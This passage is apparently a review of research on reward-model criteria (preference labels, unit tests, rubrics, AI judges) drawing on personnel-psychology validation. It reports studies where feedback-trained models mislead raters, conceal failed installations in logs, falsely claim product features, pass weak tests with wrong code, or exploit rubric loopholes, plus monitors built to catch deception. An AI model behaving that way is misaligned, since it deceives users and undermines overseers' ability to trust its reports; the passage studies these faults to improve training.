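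In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, the original team said they cut long inputs because many companies still do, and withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check it. This setup is a reasonable imitation of a hurried annotator but a poor one of ordinary training, in which developers would normally let the policy read the text it is asked about.

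The finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but the critique changes the explanation. The policy could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the policy learned to be persuasive. When both had the passage, training improved accuracy instead. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of training depends heavily on whether the grader can see the evidence, but they reveal little about how often real annotators are in the first reward model's position.

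*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a chatbot that advises shoppers. After feedback training, over 80 percent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements became more common.

### Behaviour that raters only partly see

Raters see less of a policy's behaviour when it acts as an agent, because it does much of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, raters see part of what happened, form beliefs about the rest, and prefer whichever behaviour has the higher expected value given those beliefs.

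Suppose an assistant is asked to install software and the rater reads only the log. The rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failure that appears in the log at −1, and a concealed failure at −3. If the log does not mention the installation, the assistant may have skipped it, or may have tried, failed and suppressed the error message. If the rater puts the chance of concealment at 0.2, the expected value to the rater of such a log is 0.2 × (−3), or −0.6. The rater therefore prefers it to a log that shows a failure, and the labels reward concealment, the worst of the three outcomes. The rater prefers the visible failure only if they put the chance of concealment above one third.

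Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy appears to do better because raters overestimate its performance more. They also identify a less obvious fault, *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real performance so that raters will not underestimate it. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant might similarly fill its log with detail that nobody wants because the rater distrusts a sparse log.

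They prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever training produces a policy that looks as good as possible to raters but is not the best, and the best policy looks worse. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that raters are consistent and make no mistakes beyond those their beliefs cause, so real raters could do worse. Raters who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average even without seeing much, but they would have little need for the log.

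### Rating advice after the outcome

Even a rater who sees the whole response has difficulty judging its delayed effects. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who rates advice immediately is predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice can influence this prediction. A chatbot that raises false hopes will get a good rating if the user rates it before those hopes are disappointed.

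One proposed remedy is to show the rater a simulated outcome first. In the main experiment, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. After the customer decides, a second language model simulates what happens, and the rater sees this outcome before comparing two conversations. An AI judge played the rater in training, so the training results come from simulated people.

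When the judge rated conversations immediately, training raised satisfaction while the customers' benefit fell, eventually below zero. Some chatbots falsely claimed that a television had 8K resolution. When the judge knew the outcome, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two trained chatbots. They scored the benefit to each shopper as −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the full 1 given for the lowest price.

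| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before participants learned the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, participants liked both chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought, which shows why a delayed effect is easy to miss.

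This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but shopping is a favourable case because the simulator can look up whether a product has a feature. It cannot look up whether a brother will repay a loan. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is still safer than an immediate rating, because the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by misdescribing the product. That removes the incentive to mislead, but not other errors. If the simulator assumes that relatives nearly always repay, every rater who sees its outcomes will lean towards lending, and the reward model will learn their shared bias. Outcomes also involve luck, so a rater who sees only one may penalise sound advice that turned out badly.

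### Preferences that nobody has put into words

A developer can add a question about a quality that raters were not asked about, but only once someone has named that quality. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences stated criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, law and fiction. They used judgements that people had already made for their own purposes, such as votes on stories, accepted papers and prizes, instead of asking annotators to compare texts.

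For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three models:

1. One used only checks that a program can carry out, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
2. Another also used criteria written in words, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model scored.
3. The full model learned from the texts and the recorded preferences directly, and could use the criteria as well.

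They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that stated criteria capture is then:

share captured = (AUC with stated criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria captured 57 percent of the full model's gain (0.165 ÷ 0.292). The researchers call the rest the *articulability gap*.

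The gap would be misleading if the search had simply missed some good criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of undiscovered ones with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

value still undiscovered ≤ G × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

G is the improvement from the last round of searching, and μ is the proportion of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added 0.01 to the AUC and a fifth of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most 0.0025. This assumes the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers also tried to keep the full model from benefiting from irrelevant clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a text. They estimated that better wording of the criteria would have added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and a better judge about 0.03.

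In every field, stated criteria left a gap, meaning some predictable preference they did not capture. Averaged over each field's tasks, they captured at least 85 percent of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review. The gap exceeded a quarter on some tasks in mathematics and software. Criteria captured about 85 percent of the preference behind votes on jokes, which was more than expected. In peer review, they captured 64 percent of what predicts prizes, 61 percent of what predicts acceptance and 58 percent of what predicts citations. The gap tended to be larger on tasks where more people took part in the judgement.

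The gap also affected choices. When the full model and the criteria led to different picks for the papers most likely to be highly cited, the full model's picks were right 4.4 times as often as those based on the criteria. For votes on stories, they were right 1.5 times as often.

This study measures what stated criteria miss, not what preference labels miss. Two people who read texts with large gaps often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea, and it is hard to say in advance what will count as any of these. The study therefore gives a reason to keep asking for overall verdicts, because a verdict can reflect qualities the annotator could not have listed.

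Some of the gap may reflect attention or popularity rather than quality. Citations partly measure attention, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge, and readers may vote for a story because others already have. That could also help explain why the gap grows with the number of judges. The researchers removed the irrelevant influences they could identify, but the full model may have learned others. The criteria came from automated methods and existing collections, and a specialist writing a rubric for one task might have captured more. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people share but cannot put into words.

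### Experts, time and AI assistance

Raters may leave some qualities unchecked because developers spend too little on annotation. Developers could hire experts, give them hours instead of minutes, and let AI systems help them check.

More time should help when the annotator has not read the available evidence. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit produced the answer key for the question-answering task, so people can evidently settle these questions. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time, so it is less clear whether readers would do as well after seeing a persuasive case for the wrong answer. They also did not compare experts with novices. Their programmers had relevant skills and could run the code, but still approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark has about 34.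 More time would help such raters only if they used it to write harder tests.

A model can assist human judges by criticising an answer, writing tests for it, or debating another model in front of them. Researchers have reported gains in accuracy from some of these methods, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies had tried them on errors that mislead people. They also tested an automated detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on programs written by a model trained on human feedback.

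More recent work trains a monitor along with the agent it checks. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward the monitor for finding deception in the full record of the agent's actions, while a separate verifier checks the monitor's claims. This reduced deception in small models, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The method depends on the verifier being accurate enough to favour true accusations over false ones, and the experiments do not show whether such a monitor improves human judgements.

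The clearest support for assisting annotators comes from Chandna and colleagues' rerun, in which the reward model had the full passage and training led to more correct answers. Developers should be more cautious about an assistant that tells annotators what to conclude than about one that shows them more of the evidence, since participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment accepted more of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra work.

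These remedies mainly help with qualities that raters could check but don't. A security expert given a week may find the hole in a program, but can only guess how hard the program will be to maintain in five years. The expert may also never consider whether users can understand the error messages unless someone asks.

### Why missing qualities are hard to detect

Matched pairs can reveal contamination because annotators' choices change with the feature, but a quality that the ratings miss produces no such change. If two programs are identical except that one has a security hole annotators cannot find, each will win about half of the comparisons, just as if both were secure or the annotators did not care about security.

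Lang and colleagues prove that more labels cannot always make up for what raters cannot see. Suppose an assistant can install a program successfully with error messages switched on or off, the log looks the same either way, and the rater thinks the two equally likely. If the rater values success at 10 with the messages on and 2 with them off, the log is worth 6 on average, and it is still worth 6 if those values are swapped. Both sets of values therefore produce the same preferences, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of what the rater believes. A reward model could fit every label and still reward switching the messages off when the rater prefers them on.

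Agreement between raters does not guarantee accuracy either, because raters who rely on the same few simple tests will miss the same faults. In the programming task that Wen and colleagues used, two raters' judgements correlated 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct.

A developer who suspects that the labels leave out a quality such as security can measure it separately, for example by having specialists inspect the code, and then check whether the labels favour secure programs. If they do not, the developer has to find out why. Annotators who could not see the difference need help, but if they saw it and thought it unimportant, the developer has to decide whether to overrule them. This test is possible only for a quality that someone has thought of. Wen and colleagues could count the mistaken approvals because they had an answer key, and Liang and colleagues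 could calculate the harm from bad advice because they had written the product specifications.

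## Whether other criteria escape the problem

An answer key or a direct test of someone's work seems like a better criterion than a rater's opinion. In the 1980s the US military ran one of the few large studies comparing such alternatives. AI developers now have their own substitutes for preference labels, including unit tests, rubrics and AI judges. Any of these criteria may measure something other than quality, or miss part of it.

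### The Job Performance Measurement Project

The military services had usually validated their entrance tests against training grades. In the Job Performance Measurement Project, they built at least 16 types of criterion measure, all meant to serve the same purpose. According to Gottfredson, seven measured performance on specific tasks, with methods such as work samples, computer simulations and supervisors' ratings of each task. The other nine were broader ratings of clusters of tasks, dimensions of behaviour and overall effectiveness, with each type of rating drawn from three sources.

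The project's benchmark was the hands-on work sample, scored by an examiner. The National Research Council reports how other measures correlated with the hands-on scores:

| Measure | Correlation with hands-on scores |
|---|---|
| Interviews about how to do a task (three Air Force jobs) | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Written tests of job knowledge | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Ratings by supervisors, peers or the workers themselves | 0.09 to 0.45 |
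| The Armed Forces Qualification Test, taken at entry (23 jobs) | 0.10 to 0.49, median 0.26 |

The median correlation for the entrance test rises to 0.38 after correcting for the fact that the services had already turned away low scorers. In the nine Army jobs, ratings correlated 0.18 to 0.28 with hands-on scores, while knowledge tests correlated 0.35 to 0.57. Ratings, the most common criterion in civilian research, were therefore the weakest stand-in for skill at the tasks.

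Ratings may have measured qualities other than technical skill that the services wanted. Army researchers condensed about 270 variables per soldier into five factors. Two were technical and drew on the hands-on and written tests. The other three were effort and leadership, personal discipline, and fitness and military bearing, which came mainly from ratings and administrative records. Measures of personality and interests helped predict these three factors but added little to predictions of the technical ones. A work sample can show whether a mechanic can repair an engine while an examiner watches, but not how carefully they work on an ordinary day.

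Hands-on tests also left out tasks that were too dangerous, slow or expensive to stage, so the Air Force added interviews. Scores on single tasks could be unreliable too. When Marine riflemen repeated the tests, their two scores correlated 0.73 for land navigation but only 0.27 for first aid.

Experts also had to weight the tasks, and they gave live rifle fire a quarter of a rifleman's total score. Aptitude tests predicted navigation much better than shooting, so this choice affected how valid the tests looked, and the wrong weights would have distorted the criterion.

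Written knowledge tests were cheaper, but they shared a format with the entrance tests. Someone who is good at multiple-choice questions will tend to do well on both, whether or not the job requires that skill. Aptitude scores predicted the written tests better than the hands-on tests in all 13 jobs where the researchers compared them. Some of that difference could be real, since knowledge may depend on aptitude more than performance does, but part of it is probably contamination from the shared format.

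Several results of the kind Cronbach and Meehl recommended support the hands-on tests. For example, scores rose with experience. Among Marine riflemen, technical aptitude predicted hands-on scores better than verbal aptitude did, whereas both predicted written test scores about equally well. Even so, few employers have followed the military's example. The National Research Council notes that psychologists had long considered the job sample the most convincing measure in principle, but that it was usually impractical because it cost too much to develop and administer.

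### Sales and output records

Records of sales, output, absences or accidents cost much less, because employers already keep them. Gottfredson recounts critics' objections that such records cover only part of performance and reflect working conditions that the worker does not control. Sales totals are contaminated by differences in territory, since a salesperson with a wealthy territory will outsell an equally good colleague in a poor one. They are also deficient because they omit whether the salesperson trained a new colleague or misled a customer.

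Even a perfectly accurate sales count can be contaminated by differences between territories and omit parts of the job. Comparing people within the same territory would reduce the contamination but wouldn't fix the omissions. Accident records have another problem, because accidents are rare and a careful worker may have one by bad luck.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Unit tests and answer keys avoid some of this contamination because every response to a task gets the same check. The check can still pass bad work (a *false positive*) or fail good work (a *false negative*).

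False positives matter more for training if they are consistent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. A weak set of tests produces systematic errors, because it accepts the same faulty program every time.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the damage in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang used five random seeds and repeated the experiment with two other small models.

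The weaker tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set. On review, about 48 percent of these were definitely wrong, while others reflected problems with the tests. These false passes inflated the reward by more than 8 percentage points. Yet the two copies ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks scored with the larger set. The rate of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong programs. Training seems to have kept rewarding mistakes the model already made, without teaching it to look for weak tests.

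This is reassuring only for small models and short training runs. Zhang cites an arithmetic experiment in which researchers deliberately inserted false passes. Consistent false passes left models stuck at a low level or made training collapse, while random ones did not. More capable models can also find ways to pass that small models would not. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves the official solution from the internet instead of solving the problem.

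An agent can pass undeservedly without cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven requested tests, and they worked, but it received credit even though it put them in a new file when the grading rubric required an existing one. The paper treats the case as a problem with the task's specification or its checker because there is too little evidence of deliberate exploitation.

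A larger study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), compared tests with the judgement of people who maintain software. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI systems had proposed to three open-source projects, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them who had written each change. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI systems' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for this strictness.

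Even after that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, so the figure does not measure what current systems can do, but it does show how much tests can leave out. The maintainers are an imperfect criterion too, since they rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had accepted.

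Tests can also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that open-source contributors often write tests to confirm one particular change. A different but equally good solution may therefore fail and be penalised during training. This fault seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample, where the tests had rejected an acceptable solution to only one of the 27 problems that maintainers checked.

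In mathematics, the usual check covers only the final answer. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning behind 20 to 40 percent of the correct answers from various language models. The share fell during training but did not reach zero. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined a model trained only on final answers. As the model made more attempts at each competition problem, the proportion it answered correctly at least once kept rising, but the proportion it solved with sound reasoning was much lower and levelled off at around 64 attempts.

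Whether this is a fault depends on the conceptual criterion. An engineer who needs a number may not care how the model found it, but a student trying to learn the method does.

### How rubrics produce a score

When no test exists, a developer can write down what a good answer should contain. The developer then has to choose the criteria, decide how a judge will apply them, and combine the results.

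*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) derives its criteria from preference labels. A language model reads 1,000 pairs of responses and lists 5 to 15 differences between the responses in each pair. A program then merges criteria that measure the same thing. For one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, from which the method selected 20. An AI judge scores responses from 0 to 10 on each criterion.

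The wording of the criteria matters a lot. If a rubric only requires a reply to be "helpful, factual, and clear", the judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that states a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30. Roy and colleagues measure this weakness by having one model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. Their *fool rate* is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and that another model confirms as exploits.

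The original rubrics had a fool rate of 46.4 percent. Roy and colleagues rewrote criteria to close loopholes, for example by capping the score of a response that lacks something essential. The rate fell to 36.0 percent, but the judge predicted preference labels no better than before. Separately, they dropped criteria that often distinguished two responses but did not favour the one people had chosen. The judge's accuracy in predicting the labels rose from 65.0 to 68.6 percent, but the fool rate was still 43.2 percent.

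Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how easily a rubric could be fooled. Among the rubrics from other methods in the comparison, Inverse CAI had relatively high agreement (0.56, where 1 is perfect) and a fool rate of 52 percent, while Auto-Rubric had low agreement (0.32) and a fool rate of 30 percent. The fool rates are approximate, because people agreed with only about 73 percent of the exploits that the checking model confirmed.

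A rubric derived from preference labels can also preserve their contamination. If annotators like bulleted lists, "uses bulleted lists" will be among the criteria that predict their choices. A developer can read this criterion and delete it, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model.

Combining the results is usually a matter of adding points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing instead. They treat each criterion as an exam question and the response as the candidate:

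P(response meets the criterion) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Here z is the overall quality of the response, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with quality. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the sigmoid, converts any number into a probability. A small network, updated throughout training, predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains which criteria the response met, given the starting assumption that quality is normally distributed.

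Suppose a rubric for advice about lending money to a brother has three criteria. The easy one is to mention that he may not repay (b = −1), the medium one is to discuss the relationship (b = 0), and the hard one is to suggest workable written terms (b = 1). One answer meets the first two and another meets the last two. If each criterion is worth the same number of points, both answers score two thirds. With a = 1 throughout and a standard normal starting assumption, the estimated quality is 0.34 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second. The second is lower because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of poor quality than failing a hard one.

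Giving more weight to criteria with higher discrimination may not be what the developer wants, because discrimination measures how much a criterion reveals about overall quality, not how much it matters. Whether an answer warns about a dangerous drug interaction might have little to do with how well it meets the other criteria. The model would then tend to learn a low discrimination for the warning, and leaving it out would barely reduce the reward. With fixed points, the developer can at least mark the warning as essential. Yazdani and colleagues restrict the method to rubrics whose criteria all reflect one shared quality, and suggest using several quality scales where a rubric contains trade-offs.

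Their method raised the average share of criteria that responses met by 1.7 percentage points for one small model, compared with training on points. For two others the difference was −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. A clearer benefit was that the method needed fewer judgments. It came within 0.1 points of ordinary training on all the criteria while judging only the most informative half. The experiment measured success with the rubric itself, though, so it could not detect a loss in any quality the rubric omitted.

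### What CARMO's theorem proves

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a result that appears to rule out a complete fixed rubric. For any finite list of criteria that each give every response a number, there exists a true reward R that is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of those numbers. The best prediction of R from such a sum is R's average, the same prediction the developer would make without a rubric. The proof constructs R to be uncorrelated with each criterion, which is possible whenever there are enough different responses.

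Length alone can illustrate the construction. Suppose answers are one, two or three pages long, each equally often, and their true values are −1, 2 and −1. Value has no correlation with length because it rises and then falls by the same amount. But length determines value completely, so a developer who wrote "about two pages" as the criterion would predict value perfectly. The theorem rules out only weighted sums of the original scores, and the information in those scores can still be used in other ways.

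More importantly, the theorem shows only that such a reward exists, not that it is likely to describe what people want from a legal summary or a computer program. Spangher and colleagues provide estimates that are more relevant to ordinary tasks. They found that stated criteria captured most of the predictable preference in every field they studied.

Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to argue for their own method, in which a language model writes new criteria for each prompt. Adapting criteria is sensible, because a history essay might need depth of analysis where a fixed rubric would reward tidy bullet points. But the theorem is not a reason to prefer adaptive criteria to fixed ones. If the model always writes the same criteria for the same prompt, its final score is also a fixed function of prompt and response, so some true reward is uncorrelated with that score too. Gupta and colleagues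 say the theorem is meant to give insight into how fixed criteria fail, not to refute their performance in practice.

### AI judges as raters

Rubrics and preference comparisons both increasingly depend on AI judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 such judges from four providers for the faults that psychologists look for in human raters. The preregistered study used 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays from a public collection. Nearly all the judges scored every essay three times. Two trained people had also scored each English essay.

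The judges differed most in severity. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge scored the Portuguese essays an average of 30 points above the human reference, and the harshest scored them 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores were still similar, from 0.47 to 0.56, because correlation ignores a constant difference. On the English essays, average scores from the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15 to 33 percent of the scale, compared with about 1 percent for the two trained people. A range across 11 judges will exceed a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the judges.

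A judge's severity cancels out when the same judge compares two answers to the same prompt, just as a supervisor's leniency does, but it matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays had passing human scores but were failed by one of the harsher judges. Adjusting that judge's scores by a constant, using 100 human-scored essays, reduced this to 10 percent. The adjusted judge then passed another 16 percent that had failing human scores, because a constant adjustment could not remove its disagreements about particular essays.

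Having the same judge score an essay again does not remove its errors either. One or two scores per essay were enough to make a judge's results highly repeatable, but averaging repeated scores did not make them as accurate as human scores. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's errors were larger than the difference between two trained people's scores.

In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the judges seemed at least as prone to halo as trained people, but the two groups had scored different essays on different scales. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two of the English sets on the same traits as the human raters, and the judges seemed less prone to it. The typical correlation between a judge's scores for separate traits, beyond what the statistical model expected, was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second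 set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the question as open because the estimates vary greatly with the method of calculation. In another test, scoring each trait in a separate request roughly halved the judges' halo.

The provider of an AI judge can replace it with a new model, a problem with no close equivalent among human raters. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average severity changed in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than version 4.5, while a newer Amazon model scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor. A school that changed versions between two years could mistake the change in severity for a change in its students' writing, and a developer who changed judges partway through a project could mistake it for a change in the policy.

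The study covers essays, and the Portuguese reference scores came from websites that did not identify their raters. The ranking of judges by severity also changed substantially when Sunkavalli reworded the English instructions. The exact figures may therefore not apply to chatbot answers, but they show that two judges with similar correlations can behave very differently.

### What a judge inherits from human labels

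A developer who trains a judge on preference labels is in effect building another reward model, which will learn the annotators' shared biases. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, also passes on such biases. Gupta and colleagues, for example, trained small judges to reproduce GPT-4's criteria and scores, so they could also learn GPT-4's mistakes.

Label errors cause a subtler problem when developers use labels only to choose between finished judges. Suppose the labels are right 80 percent of the time. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the annotators', will agree with the labels in 77 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). A judge that copies every label will agree in 100 percent of cases but be right in only 80 percent. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement will therefore pick the worse one. Similarly,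 calibrating a judge to match human scores that are too harsh will make the judge too harsh.

An odd preference held by one annotator in 500 has little effect on a reward model, but if a single AI judge replaces the annotators, the same preference affects every label. Several judges from different providers might help, unless their developers trained them on similar data. The judge may also share the policy's blind spots. When Zhang asked two leading models to assess their own wrong programs that had passed the weak tests, the models were poor at recognising the errors, though two models on one benchmark are thin evidence.

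### Where the trade is favourable

| Substitute | Faults it reduces | Faults it adds or keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and known answers | Effects of tone, length and flattery | Bad work that passes every time, good work that fails a narrow test, and anything the check does not cover |
| Rubrics | Private definitions of quality and hidden weights | Missing criteria, loopholes in the wording and errors by the judge that applies them |
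| AI judges | Cost and some of the inconsistency between ratings | One judge's quirks in every label, shifts between versions and biases inherited from human labels |

A checkable reward is the best choice when the check covers nearly everything the user wants and is hard to pass without doing the task properly. Examples are a calculation with one right answer, if the user needs only the answer, and a small program with a precise specification and thorough tests. Annotators are weakest on such tasks because they may approve wrong work that looks right. A checkable reward is less suitable for a change to a large software project, where the code must pass the tests but maintainers also care about how it is written. There it makes sense to use tests for what they cover and human ratings for the rest, much as the Army used work samples for technical skill and ratings for effort and discipline.

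Rubrics suit tasks where people can name most of what matters in advance, such as a medical answer that must mention certain warnings. They work less well for fiction, where more of what readers like is hard to state, and for personal advice where users want different things. A rubric could still catch an omission in the advice about the brother's loan, but it would have to allow for users who prefer warmth to a list of risks.

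The case for an AI judge depends mainly on what it replaces. A consistent judge may well be better than a large number of careless labels, especially for comparing answers to the same prompt. Replacing a smaller number of careful expert judgements saves money, but if the judge's errors on the subject are unknown, it also carries a risk that agreement figures cannot measure.

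## Which validation practices carry over

Every criterion is somewhat contaminated and deficient, so developers need ways to check the one they use. Personnel psychologists have developed several, and most would work on preference labels with little change. A framework from 1989 shows which part of the argument each one can test.

### A chain of inferences

An employer who hires by test score is betting that high scorers will do the job well. Nobody can observe all of a person's job performance, so the employer has to support this belief indirectly. The psychologists John Binning and Gerald Barrett distinguished three ways of doing so:

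- Through the criterion measure: test scores predict supervisors' ratings, and the ratings reflect job performance.
- Through an ability: the test measures an ability, such as mechanical reasoning, and that ability contributes to job performance.
- Directly: the test is a fair sample of the job, as when a typist takes a typing test.

Most studies of hiring tests report how well test scores predict ratings and assume that the ratings reflect performance. The National Research Council warns that the implications of such a study depend first on the criterion measure, here the ratings, and only second on the size of the correlation.

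The same links exist when developers train a language model on preferences, with one addition at the end:

| Link | Personnel selection | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor to criterion measure | Test scores predict ratings | Reward scores predict labels |
| Criterion measure to conceptual criterion | Ratings reflect job performance | Labels reflect the quality of responses |
| Predictor to the attribute behind it | The test measures an ability | The reward score responds to features such as accuracy |
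| Attribute to conceptual criterion | The ability contributes to job performance | Those features make responses better for users |
| Use of the predictor to its results | The people hired do well | Training on the reward produces a better policy |

Accuracy on held-out labels, which the reward model did not see in training, tests only the top row, but it can be informative there. In *DualEval* (2026), for example, where guessing would score 50 percent, a public reward model picked the response that people preferred in 71 percent of mathematics comparisons but only 57 percent of coding comparisons.

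Agreement with held-out labels reveals little about whether a reward model measures quality. Suppose annotators' scores depend on quality and confident tone, which are uncorrelated, and the scores correlate 0.6 with quality and 0.8 with tone. A reward model that measured only tone would correlate 0.8 with the scores and 0 with quality. A second reward model that correlated 0.96 with quality and 0.28 with tone would also correlate 0.8 with the scores (0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28), so held-out labels could not distinguish this almost perfect model from the worthless first one.

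Multiplying the two known correlations, 0.8 and 0.6, gives 0.48 for the correlation between reward and quality, but this is correct only if the reward model's errors in predicting the annotators are unrelated to quality. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) similarly multiplies the validity of successive stages to set an upper limit for tests of AI agents, and describes the result as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. That caution is necessary because the correlation in this example could be anywhere from zero to 0.96.

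### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses for which the right choice is known. This works only if the score predicts how good the trained policy will be, which is the last row of the table.

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark of this kind. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who built the successor, *RewardBench 2*, suspect that some developers had fitted their models to the original test.

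RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. The benchmark relies mostly on correctness checks instead of annotators' preferences, so its results provide some evidence about quality as well as about labels.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses written by Tulu 3, a small open language model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose, averaged over seven other tests. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts performance in best-of-N sampling, although the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

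The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a version of Tulu 3 that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but suitable ones with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, averaging near 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different language model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompt. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so their results would not show any later decline from over-optimisation.

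They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a leading reward model to their own policy instead of using the model itself.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. When the researchers trained the same policy with each model, the reward rose in both cases, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

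The reward models differed in how often they had sound reasons for their correct choices. For instance, when someone's presentation has gone badly, a reward model might correctly prefer a comforting reply, but only because the reply uses bullet points. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 percent of its correct choices, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models in the study, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

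That contrast depends heavily on the collapsed policy. For the six other trained policies whose results Lai and colleagues tabulate, the correlations work out at 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still correlates better, but six policies are too few to establish how much better. The stricter score's criterion is also contaminated, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked as the soundest reasoner.

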